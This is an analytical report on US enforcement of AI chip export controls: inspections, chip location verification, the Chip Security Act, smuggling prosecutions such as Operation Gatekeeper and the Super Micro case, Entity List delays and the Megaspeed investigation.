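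A few dozen checks are not many for a country with thousands of buyers of American technology, and China's commerce ministry still controls their timing. The threat of being put on the Unverified List is also weaker for AI chips than for ordinary goods. A Chinese company already needs a licence for the chips, so being listed takes little away from it unless it also buys uncontrolled American products. Officers cannot check smuggled chips, because they have no export record showing where the chips are.

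More officers in Beijing would not solve this. BIS can choose whether to carry out the second step against a large Chinese company, and an administration that suspended the Affiliates Rule for the sake of trade talks might well choose not to. The sale of H200s to ByteDance and Tencent made the problem matter more in practice, because each company's chips would fill about 1,250 servers and an officer needs the ministry's agreement to count any of them.

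### What an officer in the server hall can't see

An inspection is good evidence only of what the buyer had that day. The buyer usually knows the date in advance and can borrow servers for it, display lookalikes, or ship the real ones out a week later. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in a case over servers made by Super Micro, an American company, deceived inspectors. Reading the chips' serial numbers through software can expose empty cases, but only if the officer insists on it and knows enough to notice a faked screen.

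A visit does not reveal remote use either. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, complained of reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To detect this, an officer would have to go through the operator's customer records, which is closer to an audit than an inspection and could take weeks.

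### The chance of a visit

A rough formula gives the chance that an officer sees a particular data centre in a given year:

chance of a visit = officers × visits per officer per year × share of visits to AI data centres ÷ number of such data centres

BIS publishes no count of the foreign sites that hold controlled chips, so these numbers are illustrative. If two officers cover Southeast Asia and each makes 135 visits a year, a fifth of them to AI data centres, they make 54 data centre visits a year. If the region has 300 AI data centres, each has an 18 percent chance of a visit in a given year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

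| Case | Visits to AI data centres | Chance per site |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 54 | 18% |
| One officer | 27 | 9% |
| Five officers | 135 | 45% |
| All visits go to AI data centres | 270 | 90% |
| 1,000 sites | 54 | 5% |
| Each data centre takes as long as three ordinary checks | 18 | 6% |

The region would get about five officers if its share grew in line with the 2027 request. With an 18 percent chance of a visit each year, a site has a 55 percent chance of at least one visit in four years, which is about as long as many operators keep their chips in front-line use. Officers don't choose sites at random, so the chance is higher than these figures for a suspicious company and lower for an ordinary-looking one.

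By this formula, BIS could raise the chance fivefold without hiring anyone if it sent its officers only to AI data centres, but then nobody would check aircraft parts or machine tools.

Companies can do some of the inspections themselves. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia does its own post-shipment checks at customers' sites and says it will continue them. Nvidia's inspectors know the hardware better than most export control officers do, but they are checking their employer's customers.

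### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would replace part of an inspection visit with a measurement. A trusted computer at a known place, say in Singapore, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it and returns the result. The signature proves which chip responded, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be.

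Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or about 200 in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × speed ÷ 2

A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the trusted computer that sent the signal if it travelled by fibre, and within 750 kilometres by any route. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a computer in Singapore in less than about 13 milliseconds. The method is hard to cheat because a smuggler can't speed up a reply, and delaying it only makes the chip look farther away. Using several trusted computers narrows the chip's possible location to the area where their ranges overlap.

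Network congestion can also slow a reply, so a slow reply does not prove that anyone has moved the chip. The method is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would need a trusted computer very close by to prove that it is not in China. If someone managed to copy a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could reply in place of the chip while the chip was in Shenzhen.

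Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* says the tracking is expected to give a general, country-level location, and cites a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. Country-level accuracy would be enough to catch most smuggling to China but, like a visit, would not show who is logged in.

Remote checks could save many staff, because one computer can query every chip in a region each day. But if 1 percent of 100,000 chips failed to respond one day because of repairs or lost connections, BIS would have 1,000 chips to account for. It would still need officers, who could at least visit the sites where chips had not responded for weeks.

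### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some such mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department a year after the bill becomes law to require that exported chips carry a security mechanism that can reveal diversion. The department can choose the kind, and periodic on-site audits would count. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the auditors come. If the department chose audits, it would also again have too few inspectors for too many sites.

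The House text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, so a dispute over feasibility could decide how strict the rule is. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

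Nvidia's actions since then support Foster. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already monitors more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location partly from the delay in communications, the same principle that the bill's supporters proposed. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that BIS can use the results in its audits. The objection that the method is untested is therefore no longer strong, although 100,000 chips are a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold, and BIS worries about customers who would not install monitoring software willingly.

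Nvidia also used to dispute that there was a problem. When the bill appeared, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). At the December hearing he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He now argues that no company can stop smuggling alone (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

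A more serious objection, which Nvidia raised in 2025, is that a hidden off switch or back door would give hackers a way into customers' computers and make foreigners reluctant to buy American chips. Chinese regulators had already summoned the company that summer to ask whether the H20 had one. The objection doesn't apply to the current bill, because a chip that only responds to location checks can't be switched off that way. It did apply to Foster's first proposal, which, according to Reuters, would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster plans to bring back a version of that idea in 2027, requiring chips to prove they are licensed before they can connect.

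In early December 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a defence bill by October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), and negotiators were still working on a common text. Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Even if the measures passed that month, the Commerce Department would have until late 2027 to impose the requirement, which would not cover chips already installed abroad unless someone moved them.

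## Investigating and punishing smugglers

When an inspection, a tip or a mismatch in the records points to a violation, BIS can seek a civil penalty itself or ask the Justice Department to prosecute. The same special agents gather the evidence for both. They can issue subpoenas, detain goods, search premises with a warrant and make arrests, but only federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

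### Two routes to a penalty

Suppose agents learn that a distributor in California sent 50 AI servers, worth $14 million, to a Malaysian shell company that passed them on to Shenzhen. In an administrative case, BIS's lawyers send the distributor a draft list of charges, and the two sides usually negotiate a settlement. If they can't agree, an administrative law judge hears the case and the head of BIS reviews the result. BIS only has to show that the violation more likely than not took place, and normally doesn't have to show that the distributor meant to break the law. But some rules, such as the licence requirement for shipments to data centres that will serve Chinese companies, depend on what the seller knew.

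In a criminal case, an agent gives a judge a sworn statement of the evidence, and the judge decides whether it justifies an arrest. A grand jury then decides whether to indict, and at trial prosecutors must prove guilt to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Under the export control law, they must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal. Prosecutors can also charge smuggling, a separate offence that covers anyone who knowingly helps to send goods abroad unlawfully.

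| | Administrative case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | BIS's lawyers | Federal prosecutors |
| Who decides | Administrative law judge and the head of BIS, unless the parties settle | Jury, unless the defendant pleads guilty |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Intent | Usually none | Wilful for export control charges, knowing for smuggling |
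| Maximum per violation | About $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; loss of export privileges | $1 million and 20 years in prison under export control law; 10 years for smuggling |
| Usual time limit | Five years | Five years |

The distributor could face a civil penalty of up to $28 million for that one sale. The Malaysian shell company would probably never pay such a fine. Prison is a more serious threat to the people behind the company, if American agents can reach them.

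BIS can also act more quickly by issuing a temporary denial order, which needs no prior hearing and, for 180 days, forbids anyone to supply a company with goods subject to US export rules. BIS can renew the order while it investigates. The order stops honest suppliers within days but does little against a smuggler who already buys under false names.

### The people a smuggling case needs

Operation Gatekeeper, a chip smuggling case in Texas, illustrates how much staff such a case can require. According to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*, it involved BIS's Dallas office, the Dallas office of Homeland Security Investigations, and FBI offices in New York and Washington. Four prosecutors handled it, two from Texas and two from the Justice Department's National Security Division. BIS agents in San Antonio and New York wrote the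 sworn statements.

Those two agents had both come from other law enforcement agencies. One of them, Fox, joined BIS in July 2024, less than a year before the main events of the case, after four years at the Drug Enforcement Administration (*Criminal Complaint*, 2025). BIS can therefore recruit experienced investigators, which makes its plan for hundreds of new agents more realistic than if it had to train them all from scratch.

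Technical and language skills were harder to replace. The suspects messaged each other in Mandarin on an encrypted service, so the government needed certified translations, and an undercover agent had to speak Mandarin to the warehouse workers. BIS could not classify all of the goods even when it had them in its own storage. Fox lists 14 boxes of H200 chips whose specifications were unknown and 23 circuit boards that agents could not identify because someone had altered the labels.

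The Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to arrange such teams in advance. It brings together prosecutors and agents from the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and BIS in more than a dozen cities, and analysts in Washington supply leads. The strike force doesn't have a large staff of its own, since the agents still belong to their home agencies. It gives BIS access to the FBI, which has thousands of agents, so BIS's head count understates the workforce available for a large smuggling case. However, the FBI can move those agents to other work. BIS gets no such help with administrative cases, because only BIS brings them.

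### Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had bought Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo through his company, Hao Global, while lying about the customers. The company had almost no assets. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that prosecutors traced more than $50 million of its funding to China.

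The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court papers. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo that the user was in the United States. A courier collected them in November and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong without being stopped. Hsu then ordered another 300 baseboards for $55.6 million, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand, but BIS agents intercepted the first part of that order in Atlanta in February 2025.

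Hsu switched to warehouses around New York. Workers there covered the Nvidia labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents believe is made up, and the export declarations described the goods as adapters bound for Canada that needed no licence. On 10 May 2025 a representative of the logistics company that ran one warehouse told agents about 14 pallets there and 26 more on the way. It is unclear who first alerted the agents. Two days later an undercover agent watched the relabelling and asked a worker why they were doing it, and the worker said it was for "export purposes".

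After BIS removed the goods, the smugglers assumed the undercover agent had stolen them and offered $1 million to get them back. BIS let six men inspect the boxes on 27 May, received the money in a bank account the government had set up, and formally detained the goods the next morning when three trucks came to collect them. Fox values the goods at about $30.3 million. In a group chat, one participant told the others to "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

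The false declarations had been in the government's export database since 12 March, but agents did not search for the shipping company's filings until May. A blank classification field and a description such as "adapter group" would look ordinary to an analyst with no reason to suspect the exporter. In this case the database helped agents confirm a lead that a person had supplied.

Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025. According to the Justice Department, he and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October, and he and others exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. That total includes chips that never left the country, so it does not measure what China received. A judge was due to sentence Hsu in February 2026.

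Prosecutors then charged two more men. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company, of sending the inspectors and helping to prepare a false story for BIS. Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, allegedly hired the workers who changed the labels. Yuan is charged with conspiracy to violate the export control law, whereas *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) cites only smuggling and conspiracy against Gong. The charges may differ because of the evidence of intent. Agents have messages in which Yuan agreed that the inspectors would not mention China, while one of Gong's workers said that Gong never explained why they were changing the labels.

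Both men had pleaded not guilty by March 2026 and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. Yuan's lawyers can point out that he joined the group chat only after BIS had taken the goods. However, a conspiracy does not have to succeed to be a crime, and Fox also accuses him of helping to store and export a separate batch. The defence may also cite President Trump's statement, made on the day the department announced the case, that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. Those sales still needed a licence, which nobody in this network had requested.

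### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, which assembles servers around Nvidia's chips, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor.

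Prosecutors allege that the three sold servers to a Southeast Asian company that posed as the customer and passed them on to China. When Super Micro's compliance staff planned an inspection, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that they did the same before a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from real boxes to fake ones.

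Switching on a few randomly chosen servers to read the serial numbers from the chips themselves would probably have exposed the fraud. The check would have required perhaps an hour and some technical knowledge.

How the scheme came to light is less clear. Commerce officials may have asked for the inspection because they were already suspicious, or because a little-known buyer had ordered so many servers. The FBI's counterintelligence division and its New York office worked on the criminal case, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

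Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts covering export control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice, according to *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026). A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has left Super Micro's board and pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Liaw's trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defence learned that the company had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

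### Earthmade Computer

Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on 1 October 2026, a week before Sun's plea. The indictment, dated 29 September, charges him with smuggling, conspiring to violate export control law, and conspiring to launder money. He has not been convicted. Press reports have sometimes confused his case with Sun's.

Prosecutors allege that Lui bought more than $300 million of servers, submitted false documents about who would use them, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The alleged conduct ran from 2023 to 2024, and Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies normally receive money for moving goods rather than pay for the goods,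 so a bank that looked closely at those transfers had reason to report them. Nobody has said publicly whether a bank did.

The FBI says its own investigation led to the discovery. Its counterintelligence chief alleges that Lui sold technology worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Chinese government, which would be more serious than selling to private Chinese companies. Officials from BIS and from the Defense Department's criminal investigators also comment on the arrest in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

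| Defendant | Case | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Gatekeeper | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong | Gatekeeper | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial in March 2026 |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Super Micro | Pleaded guilty, October 2026 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty, trial due March 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Super Micro | Charged, has not appeared in court |
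| Greg Lui | Earthmade | Charged, arrested October 2026 |

### Two or three years from shipment to charge

Prosecutors have brought three other chip smuggling cases since mid-2025. In August 2025 they charged two people in California over exports by a small company, ALX Solutions. In November they charged four people in Florida. The Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* dates their alleged conduct from September 2023. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, from March 2026, covers three people who allegedly tried to buy chips for shipment through Thailand.

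Most dates in the table are when prosecutors say the conspiracy began. The first illegal shipment probably came somewhat later. In the Thailand case there may not have been one, since Nvidia says in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the buyers failed its checks and got no chips from it.

| Case | Alleged start | Charge or arrest | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
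| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 |
| Florida | September 2023 | November 2025 | 26 |
| Gatekeeper: Hsu | November 2024 (first shipment) | May 2025 | 6 |
| Gatekeeper: wider network | November 2023 | November and December 2025 | about 24 |
| Thailand | May 2023 | March 2026 | 34 |
| Super Micro | October 2023 or early 2024 | March 2026 | 26 to 29 |
| Earthmade | 2023 | September 2026 | 33 to 44 |

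The range for Super Micro reflects different start dates in two accounts of the indictment. China Economic Review gives around October 2023, while *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) gives around 2024.

Many operators keep chips in front-line use for about four years, and a 29-month lag takes up more than half of that time. Charging the seller also doesn't bring back chips that are already in China, and the smuggler keeps trading during the delay. If all of the Malaysian payments to Earthmade were for smuggled servers at the price of one alleged order (27 servers for $7.6 million), the company was selling about 62 servers a month. At eight chips per server, that would be roughly 500 chips for every month of delay.

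Evidence also gets worse with time, as people delete messages and leave the country. Prosecutors can no longer bring charges over a shipment once five years have passed. If Lui's first illegal sale took place in January 2023, a charge for that sale in September 2026 came 16 months before the deadline.

The agencies aren't responsible for all of the lag, because it includes time before anyone could reasonably have noticed the violation. Hsu's case moved fast, with BIS intercepting a shipment three months after the first one left and agents arresting Hsu three months after that. In the Earthmade case, the alleged conduct ended in 2024, so at least 20 months passed before the indictment. Agents may have learned of it late or waited for records from Malaysia and Singapore, or the case may have been delayed by their workload, since the average BIS agent carries 23 or more cases. Only the last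 explanation would point to a staff shortage, and outsiders can't tell which applies.

The table also leaves out undetected operations. If these have run longer than the ones that ended in charges, the typical lag is longer than two or three years.

### Companies that supplied SMIC

BIS imposes far larger penalties on established companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking machines it had sent through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. The penalty was the legal maximum of about twice the value of the machines, and it exceeded BIS's entire 2026 budget. The money goes to the Treasury, so BIS can't use it to hire staff. Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, paid a far smaller penalty in 2026, also over goods for SMIC.

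Cases like the one against Applied Materials need fewer people than smuggling cases. The company never hid who the customer was, and its invoices and shipping records showed what it had sent, so agents did not have to go undercover or trace money through shell companies. BIS also didn't have to prove intent, which would have been difficult because the breach came from the compliance staff's legal error. Applied Materials said the Justice Department had closed its inquiry without action.

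The company also had good reasons to settle that smugglers using shell companies lack. It needs BIS's approval for future exports, has shareholders who dislike uncertainty, and can pay.

These cases still need expert staff and time. BIS's lawyers and engineers faced a large company with good lawyers and had to show that the machines were still under US jurisdiction. The settlement came about four years after the shipments, which dated from 2021 and 2022.

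An agency with too few agents might therefore concentrate on large companies, and its penalty totals would rise even if it caught fewer smugglers. This might be a reasonable choice, because machines in SMIC's factories can produce chips for many years, while a smuggled server only adds to the computing power of whoever bought it. But the dollar total does not distinguish a company fined for its compliance department's error from a broker who smuggles servers.

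### Seventeen defendants in six investigations

In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, mainly about Megaspeed, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, without naming them. The public cases also total seventeen defendants: two in the ALX Solutions case, four in Florida, four in Gatekeeper, three each in the Super Micro and Thailand cases, and one in Earthmade. One Gatekeeper defendant, Hao Global, is a company, and the other sixteen are people.

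All seventeen have been charged, as the departments claim, and at least three had pleaded guilty by October 2026. The departments also refer to billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. More than four-fifths of that value comes from the Super Micro case, in which the two defendants other than Sun have not been convicted.

The government announced six chip cases in about fourteen months, while BIS was losing staff, and at least one involved an undercover operation and several agencies. This is good evidence that the government can bring complicated cases. The cases are also a small part of BIS's work. If each investigation occupied five BIS agents for a year, the six together took 30 agent-years, or a fifth of what its roughly 150 investigators work in a year.

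The number of charges, however, is an outdated measure of present capacity. Investigations take months or years, so the charges brought in 2025 and 2026 partly reflect work by people who have since left. If BIS lost investigative capacity in 2025, the number of charges might not fall until 2027 or later. Charges could also rise because the FBI gave chips a higher priority, even if BIS did no more than before.

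The number of smuggling charges does not show what share of smugglers the government catches. Six cases would imply twelve smuggling operations if the government caught half of them, but sixty if it caught a tenth. A rise from six cases to ten could mean better enforcement or more smuggling.

American charges also don't include cases prosecuted in other countries. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers that contained Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors described an Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

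The departments' other claim, that penalties across all export control cases are eighteen times higher than under the Biden administration, depends on which years are compared. BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million in April 2023 for sales to Huawei, so eighteen times the Biden total would be more than $5.4 billion. If the departments used the $324 million in penalties from 2025, they must have compared it with about $18 million, which would fit a single year with few penalties.

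BIS already has figures on how many chip leads its agents received, how many they opened as cases, how long each took, and how many they closed without action and why. These would be more informative than either claim, because the public record doesn't show whether an agent closed a lead for lack of time or because the buyer proved honest.

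## Decisions shared between departments: the Entity List and the Megaspeed case

American prosecutors can rarely reach the foreign buyer in a smuggling case, but BIS can cut off the buyer's supplies by putting it on the Entity List. BIS shares these decisions with other departments. Between October 2025 and November 2026, BIS added no one to the list, although its agents had been investigating Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips in Singapore, since 2024.

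### How a company gets on the list

The End-User Review Committee votes on additions to the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments are regular members, and the Treasury takes part "where appropriate", as BIS explained in a September 2025 listing rule. Once the chair circulates a proposal, the committee has 30 days to vote unless every member agrees to wait. A majority is enough to add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the senior bodies that settle licence disputes, and finally to the President.

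The committee needs much less evidence than a court. The export regulations require "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe a company has acted, or poses a significant risk of acting, against American security or foreign policy interests. Members can rely on classified reports, and the company gets no hearing beforehand. Afterwards it can ask in writing to be removed from the list, and BIS estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare. Export control law rules out most challenges in court.

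Someone still has to research every company proposed for the list, collecting its name in several spellings, its addresses and the facts that connect it to a forbidden use. If that took 40 hours per company, 465 additions would occupy about 11 people for a year. The research probably takes longer for Chinese companies, because few BIS staff have been able to read Chinese records.

### Thirteen months without an addition

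The committee's additions peaked shortly before they stopped. Warren gives 463 additions for 2022 and 465 for 2023. These totals count entries, and one company can have several. The 29 entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) cover 26 organisations and three addresses. Nineteen of the entries are in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates.

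BIS published that rule on 9 October 2025. In November 2025 it removed one Chinese organisation and six aliases of another from the list, saying that new information showed no significant risk (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It made no further additions until 23 November 2026, when it filed a rule listing Megaspeed and six other companies.

At the 2023 pace, BIS would have added about 520 entries during the gap. That pace was high because the United States was blacklisting many suppliers to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Even at the 2013 pace of 185 a year, BIS would have added about 200.

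In her letter, Warren correctly reports that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and had published only four Federal Register updates of any kind in 2026. She then mixes up the two figures by asking why there had been "only four additions" that year.

Trade policy fits the dates of the gap better than the government shutdown does. The shutdown doesn't explain the gap, because BIS published its last additions after it began on 1 October 2025 and the gap lasted a year longer than it did. On 9 October 2025, the day those additions appeared, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two presidents agreed on a truce three weeks later. Its published terms included no general freeze on the Entity List, but new listings of Chinese companies would have put the truce at risk.

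### The companies the administration held back

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters in June 2026.

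If the account is right, officials had already done the research and voted, and BIS only had to publish the names. The regulations set a deadline for the committee to vote but none for Commerce to publish, so an approved listing can wait indefinitely without anyone formally overturning it.

It is less clear who decided against adding the companies. Warren's letter cites reports that BIS refused to add them, and elsewhere reports that the administration blocked BIS from doing so. She asked the department to say by 12 August whether it had refused to add more than 100 companies, and if so why, and whether the committee still met regularly. In November, a Commerce spokesperson responded to wider accusations of inaction prompted by the Megaspeed case, saying the department was "aggressively enforcing its rules", according to Public Trust Tracker.

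China can retaliate against Entity List additions by restricting minerals that American factories need, and a President may reasonably judge that a steady supply matters more than a hundred listings. The harm from waiting varies by company. DeepSeek has its headquarters in China, so it already needs a licence for advanced AI chips, and a listing would mainly affect other goods. CXMT runs chip factories and buys machines, parts and materials. Some of these need no licence unless the buyer is on the list, so waiting gives CXMT time to stock up on them.

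### Shell companies and the race to list them

The Entity List covers only the names on it, so a smuggler whose company is listed can register another one online in Hong Kong or Singapore, often within a day. Officials then have to find the new company, connect it to the old one, vote to list it and publish the listing.

A simple model shows how much a listing costs a smuggling network that uses one shell company at a time. The network trades until BIS lists the shell, stops while it sets up a replacement, and starts again:

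share of trading time lost = time to replace a shell ÷ (time to list it + time to replace it)

| Case | Months until BIS lists the shell | Months to replace it | Trading time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 0.5 | 8% |
| BIS lists faster | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| BIS takes 13 months | 13 | 0.5 | 4% |
| The network struggles to replace the shell | 6 | 3 | 33% |

Making shell companies harder to replace helps more than tripling the committee's speed. Listings will probably work better for AI servers than for ordinary electronics, partly because the shells that buy servers are harder to replace. A shell that buys cheap components needs little more than a bank account, but one that buys $50 million of servers needs credit, a plausible data centre and a seller that believes its story. How long it takes to replace such a shell depends largely on how well sellers vet new customers.

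BIS can also add addresses to the Entity List, as it did in October 2025. The restrictions then apply to every company registered at a listed address, including any honest ones, but a smuggler can escape them by moving to another building.

### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 gives BIS another way to keep up, because it automatically restricts any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. A company is therefore restricted if two listed companies each own 25 percent of it.

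The rule also applies through chains of ownership. Suppose a listed Chinese company owns half of a Hong Kong trader, and the trader owns half of a distributor in Malaysia. The restrictions apply to the distributor even though the listed company's indirect share of it is only a quarter, and even if the committee has never heard of the trader or the distributor. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the policy in a press release as part of "closing the loopholes" in export controls.

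The rule moves much of the work from the committee to exporters, who have to find out who owns each customer. This can be expensive or impossible when the customer is in a country with a poor company register. BIS would save time on listings but spend some of it on licence applications and questions from exporters. Smugglers could also avoid the rule. A listed company can cut its stake to 49 percent, and a smuggler can register a shell company in a relative's name so that it has no listed owner. The rule is therefore much better at catching the ordinary subsidiaries of large Chinese groups than at catching smugglers.

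The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of the US-China trade truce. Four days before the year ran out, BIS filed a notice extending the suspension to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason. On 9 November 2026, China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months and attributed this to the latest round of trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the American extension to the truce.

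As of early December 2026 the rule is still suspended. It will come back into force after 10 January unless BIS acts again, so exporters have to prepare for ownership checks that they may never need to make. BIS has put off responding to the public comments it invited in 2025 until a later rulemaking.

### Megaspeed before the transfer

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating the company after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. The investigation began in 2024, according to the joint statement that Commerce and the Department of Justice issued on 17 November 2026. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has told lawmakers that American authorities asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).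 The joint statement does not mention this request.

In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. If Nvidia received the 2024 request, it had known of the government's interest for about half a year before it stopped selling.

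The best public description of what investigators may have been looking at is a letter that Senator Cotton's office (2025) sent to Commerce on 13 October 2025, which relies on a New York Times investigation published four days earlier. According to the letter, Megaspeed was spun off from 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and had accounted for nearly 2 percent of an American chip company's worldwide data centre sales the year before. Its offices in Malaysia and Singapore were almost empty, and American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Cotton asked Commerce to investigate, apparently unaware that it had started in 2024.

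Two percent of Nvidia's data centre sales at that time was roughly $2 billion. At the price in one of the Earthmade orders, about $280,000 a server, that would buy about 7,000 servers. One officer spending two minutes on each would take about 29 working days to count them. The June visit can't have been a full inventory unless Megaspeed had far fewer machines on site than it had bought.

Boxed chips are weak evidence of wrongdoing, since a data centre under construction has plenty of them. Whether anyone broke the law depends on facts that neither government has published. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, sellers needed a licence to supply it with the strongest chips from November 2023 onward. Shipping the chips on to China would have been an illegal re-export. But if Megaspeed was genuinely Singaporean, kept the chips where they were and rented them to Chinese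 customers online, it probably broke no American rule before November 2026.

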